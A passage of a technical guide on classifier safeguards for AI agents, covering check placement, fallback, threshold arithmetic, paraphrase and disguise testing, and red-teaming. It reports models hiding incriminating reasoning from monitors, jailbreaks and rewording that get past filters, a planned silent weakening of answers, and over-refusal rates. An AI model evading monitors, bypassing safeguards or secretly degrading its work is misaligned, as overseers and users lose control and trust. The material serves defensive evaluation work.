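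| Tool result | The text of the invoice | What the agent goes on to do with that text |
| Reasoning | The agent's notes on its next step | Any aim that the notes leave out |
| Final output | The reply to the customer | Actions that the agent has already taken |

Anthropic has extended broad coverage beyond its Fable models to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, whose checks also "review everything the model reads, not just your latest message", according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. These checks cover user messages and tool results. The model's output needs a separate check, and Anthropic's streaming classifiers can stop a response partway through.

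The agent's reasoning is the most attractive place to check, since it may reveal what the agent is trying to do before it does it. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tested ChatGPT agent, considered monitoring the reasoning more robust than checking only the final answer. But it also warned that relying heavily on monitoring during reasoning and tool use could create a single point of failure. This concern is greater with newer models, since OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and less likely to put incriminating information there. These findings concern deliberate evasion, mostly in tests where OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so the problem will not arise with an ordinary billing question. For a strict limit, checking both the reasoning and the actions is safer than relying on either alone.

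A check on a tool call prevents harm only if the software holds the call until the check finishes. Astra's monitor for unauthorised behaviour runs while the agent works, and OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. The problem is milder for text. OpenAI warned that users of ChatGPT agent might briefly see barred biological content in a summary of its reasoning or in the record of its steps, even when the system later blocked the final answer.

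A monitor also needs a way to link text from the same task. When software sends Astra separate requests without a persistent conversation identifier, OpenAI's monitor can still raise an alert, but it can't group the requests into a single task or pause that task. Developers who want the full protection have to use an interface that keeps the conversation history.

### What to do with a flag

The simplest response is to refuse. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that a classifier's refusal arrives with a special stop code, while a refusal written by the main model looks like any other reply. An agent's software has to recognise both, or it may pass on "I can't help with that" as finished work. Anthropic also charges for some requests that its classifiers refuse before any output, including those on biology, to discourage people from probing its safeguards at scale.

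With fallback, Anthropic's own apps rerun the blocked request on a less capable model, show a notice and label the new answer. The fallback model depends on the subject. From Opus 5.5, dual-use biology requests go to Opus 5, and higher-risk cybersecurity requests go to the older Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning are blocked with no fallback. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that developers who use Anthropic's API have to set up fallback themselves, either on Anthropic's servers or in their own software.

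Falling back to a weaker model suits dangers that grow with capability, since the weaker model can do less harm. It makes little sense for the billing assistant, because a weaker model would give worse tax advice than a strong one.

The notice matters whatever the reason for the restriction. Secrecy is especially harmful in an agent, which may build twenty further steps on a deliberately weakened answer. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to weaken the model's help with some AI development work without telling the user, which it estimated would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had cited national security as part of its reason for restricting such requests. The software developer Willison (2026) objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies", and notes that Anthropic withdrew the policy after an outcry from researchers.

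A third response is to pause until a person has reviewed the action, and who should review it depends on where the danger comes from. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), users of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, may have to review an action before a paused task continues. This works when the agent has made a mistake, because the user wants the task done properly, but not when the user is trying to misuse the agent. A customer seeking a refund she isn't owed will approve it, so the billing assistant should send that decision to a member of staff.

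Escalation leaves the decision to a slower process, such as a second model, as in OpenAI's two-stage design, or an investigation of the whole account. For Astra, OpenAI may send accounts that exceed certain risk thresholds to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. It can then monitor the account more closely, move it to stricter settings, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, or ban the account. A company that serves many people through one OpenAI account can attach an identifier to each user's traffic, so that one person's misuse doesn't shut out everyone else. Account review usually comes too late to stop the request that prompted it, but it can stop later ones.

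### Stopping halfway through a task

If a chatbot is stopped mid-sentence, the user can ask again, but an agent stopped mid-task may already have changed something. Suppose the billing assistant has refunded the duplicate charge but not yet sent the confirming email. It opens the customer's other invoice, which lists laboratory supplies, and a biology classifier stops it. The customer hasn't been told about the refund, and if the system restarts the task from the beginning, the assistant could refund her twice.

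The standard advice for handling a refusal was written with text in mind. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to treat partial output as incomplete and discard it. That is right for a paragraph. It is also right for a tool call the model had not finished writing, which the software should never carry out. But if the software has already carried out a completed call, such as one that issues a refund, discarding the call's text does not reverse the refund.

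Refusals will continue while the flagged material remains in the conversation, so Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* recommends removing or rephrasing the turn that caused the problem, or clearing the conversation entirely. But for many agents, the conversation is the only record of what they have done, so clearing it also deletes the evidence of completed actions, such as a refund.

Ordinary software engineering offers remedies:

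- Keep a log of completed actions outside the conversation, and give it to whichever model or person takes over.
- Give each refund a unique reference that the payment system accepts only once, so that a repeated call does nothing.
- Read and check all the material before the first action that is hard to reverse. In the example, the assistant should open both invoices before it refunds anything.

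Fallback lets the task continue but may change the quality of the rest of it. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on the less capable model after a switch unless the user changes it back, and even then the original request may trigger another fallback. AWS describes two ways to retry an interrupted Fable 5 response on another model. The new model can write the whole response again or continue from where Fable 5 stopped. Continuing saves work, but the answer then comes from two models of different ability. Hyrax (2026) quotes Anthropic's guidance that when several agents share a job, only the sub-agent that hits a refusal falls back, while the others stay on Fable 5. A developer who wants to know which model did which part has to record the model used at every step.

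Without a fallback, the task may stall. Anthropic says that in Managed Agents, its service for running agents, a refused turn ends and the session goes idle. When OpenAI's monitor intervenes in a task that runs through its API, the task stops. OpenAI warns that its checks may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. An agent that works overnight therefore needs an alert that reaches a person, or a wrong flag at midnight will leave the task stopped until morning.

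## Setting the threshold

Both the quality of the classifier and the threshold the operator picks affect how often an agent stops on a wrong flag. How low the threshold should be depends on what happens after a flag.

### Choosing the number

The simplest method is to fix a minimum recall and accept the resulting false alarms. OpenAI did this for ChatGPT agent's topic classifier, with a minimum of 0.95. An operator could do the same by taking 200 labelled messages on the barred subject, sorting them by the classifier's score and setting the threshold so that only the ten lowest fall below it. The operator should then measure recall on fresh messages, because a threshold fitted to one sample tends to do slightly worse on the next. With only 200 messages, the true recall could still easily be three percentage points above or below the measured one.

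An operator can also compare the costs of the two mistakes. Let p be the probability that a text is on the barred subject, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a miss does 1,000 units of harm. If a flag only triggers a second check, a false alarm might do 1 unit of harm, and the system should flag anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being on the subject. If a flag ends the task, a false alarm might do 50 units of harm, and the threshold rises to almost 5%. These numbers are invented, and a classifier's score is often not a true probability. Even so, the same classifier should flag much more freely when a flag triggers a second check than when it ends the task.

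ChatGPT agent's topic classifier only triggers a second check by a reasoning model, which can block an answer. In OpenAI's test on hard cases, about 35% of the reasoning model's flags were wrong. Sixteen outside testers with biosafety-related doctorates also reported 25 cases in which the agent seemed needlessly cautious about safe biology, although the main model's training may have caused some of these.

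### How common the subject is

OpenAI published the topic classifier's recall (0.960) and precision (0.737), but not the share of its test items that concerned biology. Without that share, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the classifier's false positive rate.

Suppose 5% of 1,000,000 items concern biology, and the classifier catches 48,000 of those 50,000. At a precision of 0.737, it flags 48,000 / 0.737 ≈ 65,100 items in all, so about 17,100 flags are false alarms. The false positive rate is therefore about 1.8% of the 950,000 items that are not about biology. With the same recall and precision, the rate was nearly 4% in the earlier example, where 10% of the messages were about biology, and would be about 0.35% if only 1% were.

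Now take the 1.8% as correct and give the same classifier to operators with different traffic, again with 1,000,000 items each.

| Share about biology | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 960 | 40 | 18,000 | 5% |
| 1% | 9,600 | 400 | 17,900 | 35% |
| 5% | 48,000 | 2,000 | 17,100 | 74% |
| 20% | 192,000 | 8,000 | 14,400 | 93% |

The number of correct flags changes 200-fold across the rows, but the number of false alarms hardly changes because most of the traffic in every row is about something else. At a bank whose customers rarely mention biology, 19 out of 20 flags would be wrong, even though the classifier was no worse than before. Staff reviewing those flags might well stop reading them carefully.

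Dangerous requests are much rarer than biology requests, so false positives are a bigger problem for a classifier that tries to detect harm directly. Unless its false positive rate is extremely low, most of what it blocks will be harmless.

### What two stages miss

Suppose that 50 of the 50,000 biology items are requests for dangerous help. If the topic classifier catches them at the same rate as other biology items, 48 reach the reasoning model. With a recall of 0.838, the reasoning model then stops about 40 of them, so the two stages together have a recall of 0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.80.

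Even a perfect reasoning model would stop only 48, so the first stage limits the whole system's recall. But the second stage misses eight, which is most of the loss in this example, so improving the reasoning model would help more than improving the topic classifier.

The 0.80 figure is only an illustration, because OpenAI tested only the reasoning model on deliberately hard cases. Those cases included jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of the model, so it would probably do better on plain requests. The topic classifier might do worse on disguised requests.

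For GPT-5.6, OpenAI avoided this problem by testing the stages together, again on hard cases. The system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases. Since the second stage checks only content that the first stage flags, the first stage must have flagged at least 94.8% of the biology cases.

OpenAI did not report precision for GPT-5.6, so these figures don't show the effect on harmless users. It said that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models, and that they can interfere with benign work. Users of ChatGPT and Codex can easily retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

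SecureBio's biology benchmark does cover both kinds of error. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the prompts that a model should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% and allowed 99%. Astra therefore let through about half as many dangerous prompts as Sol, but refused nearly five times as many harmless ones (4.7% compared with 1%). The two models differ in their training as well as their safeguards, so a threshold alone doesn't explain the change.

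### Many checks and many attempts

A false positive rate of 1.8% per check can disrupt many harmless tasks, because an agent may go through dozens of checks in one task. Suppose a harmless task has 50 checks and their errors are independent. The chance of getting through all 50 without a false alarm is 0.982⁵⁰ ≈ 0.40, so about 60% of harmless tasks would hit at least one. Those tasks would be delayed if a flag triggers a second check, or stopped if it blocks the agent.

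To bring that share below 5%, the operator would need a false positive rate of about 0.1% per check. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.1%, the operator would need to test the classifier on about 3,000 harmless messages, even if it flagged none of them.

Misses add up in the same way. If the classifier misses 4% of barred requests and its errors are again independent, someone who makes 20 varied attempts has a 1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 56% chance of getting at least one past it. The chance of obtaining dangerous help may be lower, because the main model can still refuse. In OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test for Astra, which sets a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

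Real errors are rarely independent. In an extreme case, 1.8% of harmless tasks would trigger a false alarm at every check and the rest would never trigger one. The rate per check would still be 1.8%, but only 1.8% of tasks would be affected instead of 60%. We would expect some of this correlation in practice, because a laboratory's stock-keeping software will mention biology repeatedly, while a tax spreadsheet may never mention it. Correlated errors therefore leave most users unaffected but make the agent almost useless for a few.

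In the extreme case, a person who sends the same text 20 times to a classifier that always gives it the same score still has only a 4% chance of getting it through. But a wording that works will keep working until somebody fixes the gap. An attacker can also learn from each failure, which could push the chance of success above the 56% expected from 20 independent attempts.

Attackers can learn from a visible block. According to Anthropic's developer account, quoted by Willison, the company first hid its restrictions on AI development work in Fable 5 because users can probe visible safeguards. The account said visible safeguards therefore have to be robust, while hidden ones could be narrower and produce very few false positives. Telling users when a block has occurred thus means accepting some extra false alarms.

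Repeated checks favour the defender when an attack needs several separate successes. Suppose a harmful project has five steps, and 20 independent attempts at each give the attacker a 56% chance of getting that step past the classifier. The chance of getting all five past is then 0.56⁵, or roughly 5%. A universal jailbreak removes that advantage because the wording that works for one step works for the others, so the chance returns to about 56%. This helps explain why OpenAI made preventing universal jailbreaks its main concern for ChatGPT agent. OpenAI also expected a serious attacker to need weeks or months of probing, which gives the company time to find and ban the account.

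Different checks on the same exchange can also make correlated errors. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports separate recall figures for prompts and the model's output. The overall figure is higher than either, so a case presumably counts as caught if either check flags it.

| Subject | Recall on prompts | Recall on output | Share missed if errors were independent | Share actually missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
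| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 5.1% | 19.4% |

In both fields the system misses about four times as many cases as independent checks would. In cybersecurity, adding prompt checks to output checks raised recall by less than one percentage point. The same cases were evidently hard for both checks. OpenAI trains the main model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make the two less likely to fail together.

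### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band a safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so a harmful request that looks somewhat safer than it is should still be blocked. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. According to its developer guide, Anthropic tunes the checks first for robustness, so benign technical work sometimes triggers them.

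The margin is also meant to absorb minor jailbreaks. If a trick shifts the boundary only slightly, the requests it lets through were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic puts the June bypass in this category. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

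This is good evidence that the bypass gave an attacker little that was new. But a large margin makes it hard for an outsider who sees the model answer a barred request to tell whether the request was dangerous or merely inside the margin, and the US government imposed export controls before Anthropic and its partners had finished reviewing the evidence. A margin also works only if the classifier scores a harmful request as at least slightly suspicious, so no reasonable margin will catch a request whose disguise makes it look clearly safe.

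Anthropic responded by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

A company can shrink the margin without lowering recall by improving the classifier. Anthropic said its August update, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, made the classifier better at telling benign biology from dual-use work, so the company could move the boundary and allow more requests. Anthropic still expects some very low-risk requests to fall inside the margin.

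### How much harmless work the margin stopped

Anthropic's figure at launch was that under 5% of Fable 5 sessions had a fallback. This includes correct flags, so it is not a false positive rate. It is also a rate per session, which even a very low rate per check could produce. If each session had 20 checks with independent results, flagging about one check in 400 would affect 5% of sessions.

An average over sessions says little about any particular kind of work. Outside reports from the summer of 2026 describe much higher rates on some tasks:

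- Several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 at launch, because the model refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, shows fallback rates that varied by benchmark and reached 100% on one called ProgramBench.
- After Fable 5 returned in July with the new classifier, a benchmark project called BridgeMind gave it 12 debugging tasks, and nine of them went to Opus 4.8. According to the blog Rentier Digital, the project's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9, mostly because BridgeMind scored every rerouted task as zero. The blogger reports a similar rate, 69%, in their own work.
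- The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes customers and researchers whose very first message triggered a block. The headline is misleading, since the 5% covers every kind of fallback and not just greetings.

This evidence gives only a rough idea of the false positive rate. With just twelve tasks, the true share of tasks interrupted in work like BridgeMind's could be anywhere from under half to over 90%. A stored memory or a file, rather than the greeting itself, may also have triggered a block on "Hello". But even a classifier with a low false positive rate per check could produce the BridgeMind result. If each debugging task involved 50 independent checks, a rate of 2.7% per check would interrupt about three quarters of the tasks.

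The reports are also compatible with Anthropic's figure, because false alarms cluster in certain kinds of work. An operator should therefore count both interrupted tasks and flagged messages, separately for each kind of task the agent performs.

Anthropic has since treated false positives as a problem to fix. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presents the adjusted safety interventions in Fable 5.1 as one of several responses to customers' concerns. Anthropic also promises on a help page to reduce false positives on Fable 5 and 5.1.

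One way to reduce false alarms is to vary the threshold by account. Anthropic considers "trust signals" from the user's account for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, while OpenAI's Astra refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts the company considers higher risk. Both approaches make sense because a classifier's precision depends heavily on the base rate. Where dangerous requests are more common, the same classifier produces more correct flags for each false alarm, so a stricter limit disrupts less harmless work. A long-standing customer with no history of misuse is less likely to send a dangerous request, so a larger share of the flags on that account will be wrong.

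## Testing against rewording and disguise

An operator sets a threshold using one collection of messages, but users can ask for the same thing in countless other ways. A classifier that catches 95% of the test messages may catch far fewer once people reword them, by accident or on purpose. Three kinds of test measure this, in rising order of difficulty:

- Ordinary paraphrase changes only the wording. "Can I deduct this invoice from my taxes?" becomes "Is this bill tax-deductible?", and the billing assistant's classifier should stop both.
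- A disguised request asks for the same barred thing but looks like permitted work. A customer might ask the assistant to check an invoice for duplicate charges and to mark the deductible lines while it is there.
- A determined attacker learns from each refusal, changes approach and tries again, for weeks if necessary.

An operator can test against paraphrase and disguise with little effort by using a language model. Testing against a determined attacker takes skilled people and much more time. The billing assistant probably doesn't need that testing, since few people would spend a week trying to get tax advice from it.

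### A protocol for paraphrase and disguise

1. Start with labelled messages from both sides of the boundary. Rewording can push a barred message through, but it can also get a harmless one blocked.
2. Have a language model write variants, perhaps ten paraphrases of every message and ten disguised versions of every barred one.
3. Confirm that each variant still asks for the same thing, and throw out those that don't.
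4. Run the classifier at the threshold it will use in service. Record its average performance over all variants and its performance on the worst variant of each message.

Average recall and worst-variant recall can differ greatly. Suppose 100 barred messages have ten variants each and the classifier catches 950 of the 1,000 variants, an average recall of 95%. If the 50 misses are spread over 40 messages, the worst-variant recall is only 60%, because someone who tried all ten variants of each message would get 40 of the 100 past the classifier. If the misses are instead all ten variants of five messages, the worst-variant recall is still 95%, and the operator has probably found a gap in the definition. Worst-variant recall also falls as the number of variants rises, so it means little unless the operator reports that number too.

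The third step is easy to neglect. If a paraphrase has turned a barred request into a harmless one, the classifier is right to change its verdict, but the test will record an error. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models decide what to protect, includes a careful check. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each of 285 prompts, and two models from other companies compared each rewrite with the original without seeing each other's verdicts. The final comparison used 262 of the prompts. The study's margins of error also account for the similarity of related prompts. An operator should do the same, because 1,000 variants of 100 messages contain less information than 1,000 separate messages.

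Testers also need to check that disguised requests really are disguised, because a good score might only mean that the disguises were poor. *HRGuard* (2026), a paper about filtering out manipulation in online relationships, matches each direct request with an indirect one that has the same category, difficulty and expected outcome. Phrases that state the aim openly were about half as common in the indirect requests as in the direct ones, and indirect phrasing was about four times as common.

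It also helps to follow each variant through to the main model's response, since a prompt can get past a classifier and still not get the barred help. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), an attack program reworded 1,440 jailbreak prompts to get them past a filter that looks for similarity to known attacks. The filter missed 16.1% of them, but only 3.3% also passed the next check, and 1.4% succeeded against the main model. The original prompts had succeeded more often, at 4.9%. The paper suggests that rewording a prompt to escape the filter may also weaken whatever made it work. However, the program tuned its wording only against the first filter, so an attacker who tuned it against the whole system could do better.

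### How often guard models change their verdict

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, ran the paraphrase test on six guard models that anyone can download. Their study concerns harm in a model's responses rather than the subject of a user's request, so its numbers don't carry over directly to topic classifiers, but the method and several of its pitfalls do.

The study began with prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting hate speech. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote responses, paraphrased them and removed those paraphrases it judged to have changed the meaning. Each guard model gave every version a safety score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold. A label flip is a change in verdict when only the wording changes. Pinneri and Louizos used a worst-case measure, counting a response as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases fell on the other side of the threshold.

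| Guard model | Flips when confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Flips when ambiguous | Flips when confidently safe (0.75 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

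Flips in the ambiguous band are unsurprising, because a small change in score can cross the threshold. The other two columns matter more. Depending on the guard model, 36% to 75% of the responses it had confidently scored as unsafe had a paraphrase that it scored as safe. For every model, less than 1% of confidently safe responses had a paraphrase scored as unsafe. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that rewording is much more likely to let harmful text through than to get harmless text blocked.

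However, the figures for unsafe responses rest on very few cases. Pinneri and Louizos don't state how many responses fell into each band, but 59.09% of all the responses that Llama Guard 3 8B scored below 0.5 flipped, and the smallest count that fits is 13 out of 22. If there were 22, at most 18 were confidently unsafe, the band in which half flipped. (With 20, ten would have flipped, and the other two responses couldn't account for the remaining three flips.) Nine flips out of 18 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 74%. Confidently unsafe verdicts often flipped in all six models, so that finding is fairly safe, but the ranking of the models is not.

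Some of the flips may also be correct. Pinneri and Louizos tested their meaning judge on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. At the working threshold, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were equivalent. Accepting only its most confident judgments raised this to 92%, but it then missed more than 90% of genuine paraphrases. In one published pair, "Don't let anyone in" scored 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" scored 0.90. The second sentence does not rule out authorised visitors, so a higher safety score is at least defensible.

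A smaller test avoids this problem by using paraphrases that people wrote and checked. They are different ways of declining to answer, all plainly harmless. Llama Guard 3 8B gave most of them scores close to 1, but for at least one prompt, replacing the standard refusal with "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" changed the score by 0.99. So rewording can change the score greatly without changing the meaning, even if this is less common than the automated test suggests.

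### Training for consistency

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guard models to give all paraphrases of a response the same score. For each set of paraphrases, the method picks a target score and adjusts the model to reduce the average distance between the paraphrases' scores and that target.

Using the mean as the target pulled scores upwards, so the models became consistent partly by calling everything safe, and their accuracy fell. A better method chooses the target based on how the paraphrases' scores are spread. If a few score much higher than the rest, it uses the 25th percentile, so those few can't raise the score of the whole set. If a few score much lower, it uses the 75th percentile. For an even spread, it uses the 40th, which is slightly cautious.

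With these targets, the average flip rate across the three bands and six models fell from 36.1% to 14.9%, and accuracy on a separate safety benchmark rose by about 2.5%. But the fall in the flip rate is misleading, because scores can move between bands without changing any verdict. For example, temperature scaling, a standard correction that makes extreme scores less extreme, cut ShieldGemma 9B's average flip rate across the bands from 29.8% to 1.1%, even though it can't change any verdict at a threshold of 0.5.

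The improvement is smaller when flips are counted at the threshold itself. Averaged over the six models, training reduced the flip rate from 68% to 45% among responses with an unsafe verdict, but raised it from 1.6% to 2.6% among those with a safe verdict. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the rate among unsafe verdicts fell only from 59% to 50%. An operator who tries this kind of training should therefore measure flips at the threshold the system will use.

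Verdicts can be consistent and still be wrong. After training, ShieldGemma 2B had the lowest band average of the six models, at 6.5%, but it was right on only 49% of the benchmark, about the same as random guessing.

A topic classifier may be more robust to paraphrase than these guard models. Rewording a biology question leaves most of its biological content intact, whereas a small change of tone can turn an insult into a neutral remark. We can't confirm this from the recall OpenAI published for ChatGPT agent's topic classifier, because the test used text resembling the agent's usual traffic.

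### Disguised questions for models with a set role

Disguise is a harder test than rewording because it deliberately removes the surface clues that survive a paraphrase. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured its effect in *OffTopicEval* on 21 assistants with narrow jobs, such as helping bank customers, scheduling medical appointments and answering staff questions. They call these assistants agents, but test only question answering, not tool use. Each assistant is a language model with no separate classifier to guard it, only written instructions that describe its role, what it may and may not do, and how to turn away anything else.

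The out-of-scope questions come from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Lei and colleagues put the same 3,351 questions to every assistant, first in plain form. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters then rewrote each question 21 times to resemble the normal work of each assistant while keeping the same answer. This produced 70,371 disguised questions in English alone.

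A disguised exam question that keeps its meaning must also keep its correct answer, so checking the answer is a much stronger test than a general judgement of similarity. About 99% of the disguised questions that Lei and colleagues could check this way kept the same answer. A judge model also rated 98.6% as keeping the content of the original. To measure wrongful refusals, the researchers added 50 questions for each assistant that three people agreed were in scope.

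The table gives the English results for nine of the models.

| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Plain out-of-scope questions refused | Disguised questions refused | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
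| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% | 73.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |

Qwen-3 235B correctly refused 99.3% of plain questions but only 28.7% of disguised ones, so an operator who tested only plain questions would have had no warning of the drop. GPT-5 let more than a third of the disguised questions through. Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate hardly changed, which shows that good resistance to this kind of disguise was already possible in 2025. Unlike most models, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused far more disguised questions than plain ones. The disguised wording may have reminded it of its role, but the results don't establish the cause.

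The overall score hides much of this. It is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate A and the average refusal rate R, where R counts plain and disguised questions equally. For Qwen-3 235B:

R = (99.32 + 28.70) / 2 = 64.01

Score = 2 × 99.05 × 64.01 / (99.05 + 64.01) ≈ 77.8

Qwen scores nearly 78 even though it answers seven out of ten disguised questions. If R counts only the disguised questions, its score drops to 44.5. Mistral 24B has a similar score, 80.0, but different faults. It stops about three quarters of the disguised questions but turns away more than a quarter of the legitimate ones. An operator has to know which of these faults a model has, so the three rates are more useful than the score.

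Letting a model reason before it answers had no consistent effect. Reasoning raised the share of disguised questions that Qwen-3 30B refused from 24.0% to 93.1%, but lowered it from 17.5% to 3.9% for Qwen-3 32B. Lei and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes models more likely to find a justification for answering, which fits the 32B model but not the 30B one. Settings like this can evidently matter as much as the choice of model, so operators should test the exact configuration they will deploy.

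These results come from models that had to enforce the limits themselves. The same disguises could also work on a separate classifier that reads only the question. A classifier that also reads the answer has an advantage, because an answer about chemistry still looks like chemistry however the question was worded. Newer models have replaced most of those in the table, so the figures show how misleading a test with only undisguised questions can be, but they don't show how current systems would perform.

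### Other languages

Lei and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese and Hindi with 12 downloadable models. On average, the models refused 26% of the disguised questions in English, 34% in Chinese and 44% in Hindi. Part of the apparent improvement is over-refusal, since the same models also wrongly refused 12% of the in-scope questions in English, 14% in Chinese and 19% in Hindi. Mistral 24B refused 97% of the disguised questions in Hindi, but it also refused just over half of the in-scope ones.

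The researchers also translated the disguised English questions instead of writing new ones in each language, which may have made some of them less convincing. A native speaker could probably write better ones. An operator with Hindi-speaking customers should have variants written in Hindi and check the in-scope questions in Hindi too.

### Two fixes and their cost

Lei and colleagues tried two short additions to the end of each user message, neither of which needs any training. The first is an instruction to reduce the question to its simplest form and respond to that, which removes much of the disguise. The second is a reminder to disregard the text above and go back to the original instructions.

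| Model | Addition | Disguised questions refused | In-scope questions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Simplify | 63.4% → 74.5% | 99.1% → 98.4% |
| GPT-5 | Reminder | 63.4% → 73.4% | 99.1% → 98.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Reminder | 4.2% → 85.4% | 99.6% → 98.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Simplify | 37.3% → 70.6% | 96.7% → 81.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Reminder | 37.3% → 93.8% | 96.7% → 56.6% |
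| Gemma 3 27B | Reminder | 18.2% → 69.3% | 73.7% → 37.1% |

The reminder helps Llama 3.3 70B much more than it hurts it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it raises the refusal rate for legitimate questions from about 3% to 43%, which is too high for most products. With Mistral 24B, it reduces the share of legitimate Hindi questions accepted to less than one in five. GPT-5 accepts almost as many legitimate questions with either addition, but still answers about a quarter of the disguised ones.

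The plain results don't predict which models will react badly, so an operator who adds a sentence like this also has to rerun the in-scope half of the test. Simplifying first could also help a separate classifier, which could read both the simplified question and the original. The simplifying step would then need its own test, because a disguise might fool it too.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of disguises can't represent someone who learns from each refusal. Lei and colleagues make this point about their own benchmark and call a high score on it necessary but not sufficient. By disguising a coding question further, they got ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer it even though it fell outside the models' assigned roles, but they withheld the details.

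To test against such attackers, developers employ or invite skilled people to try to break the safeguards, which is called red-teaming. Red-teamers usually look for a universal jailbreak, which works across a whole class of barred requests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues estimated that people spent over 3,000 hours attacking an early version of the first Constitutional Classifiers. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's to most of the target questions.

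The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had more success against OpenAI. Over four rounds of attacks and repairs, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched them all. OpenAI had given the institute information that an ordinary attacker would lack, including the text of its policy and the reasoning of the model that judged the content. This access makes the test harder than real conditions but the result more informative, because it reveals weaknesses that an outsider might need months to find.

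Other testers had less inside knowledge. The 16 testers with biosafety-related doctorates sent OpenAI 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded its internal thresholds for biological risk. For each of these, OpenAI either fixed the cause or decided on review that the content was allowed. FAR.AI found three weaknesses in 40 hours, each of which defeated some but not all layers of the defence.

OpenAI also used the exercise to test its account reviews. It ran two days of the testers' traffic through its normal process, which queued every active tester for high-risk human review, and staff banned the accounts. This is encouraging, because a jailbreak is less useful if its user soon loses access. But testers who ask about biological weapons all day are easier to spot than someone who mixes a few such questions into ordinary work.

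The Hacker News (2026) reports that an outside bug bounty for Fable 5, paying people for the weaknesses they found, ran for over 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts the total testing time at thousands of hours, including work by the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic staff. However, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*, Anthropic acknowledged that UK AISI had made early progress towards a universal jailbreak. Anthropic described breaking the cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

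Hours of red-teaming without a success are weaker evidence than they seem. If attackers found universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, 1,000 hours without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a rate higher than about one per 330 hours. A popular model could face that many hours of attacks in a day. The rate also isn't constant, because a few gifted attackers find most of the jailbreaks, and the seven attacks on OpenAI's system suggest that inside information helps a lot. A red-teaming report should therefore include who took part, what they knew and how long they spent.

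### The Fable 5 bypass

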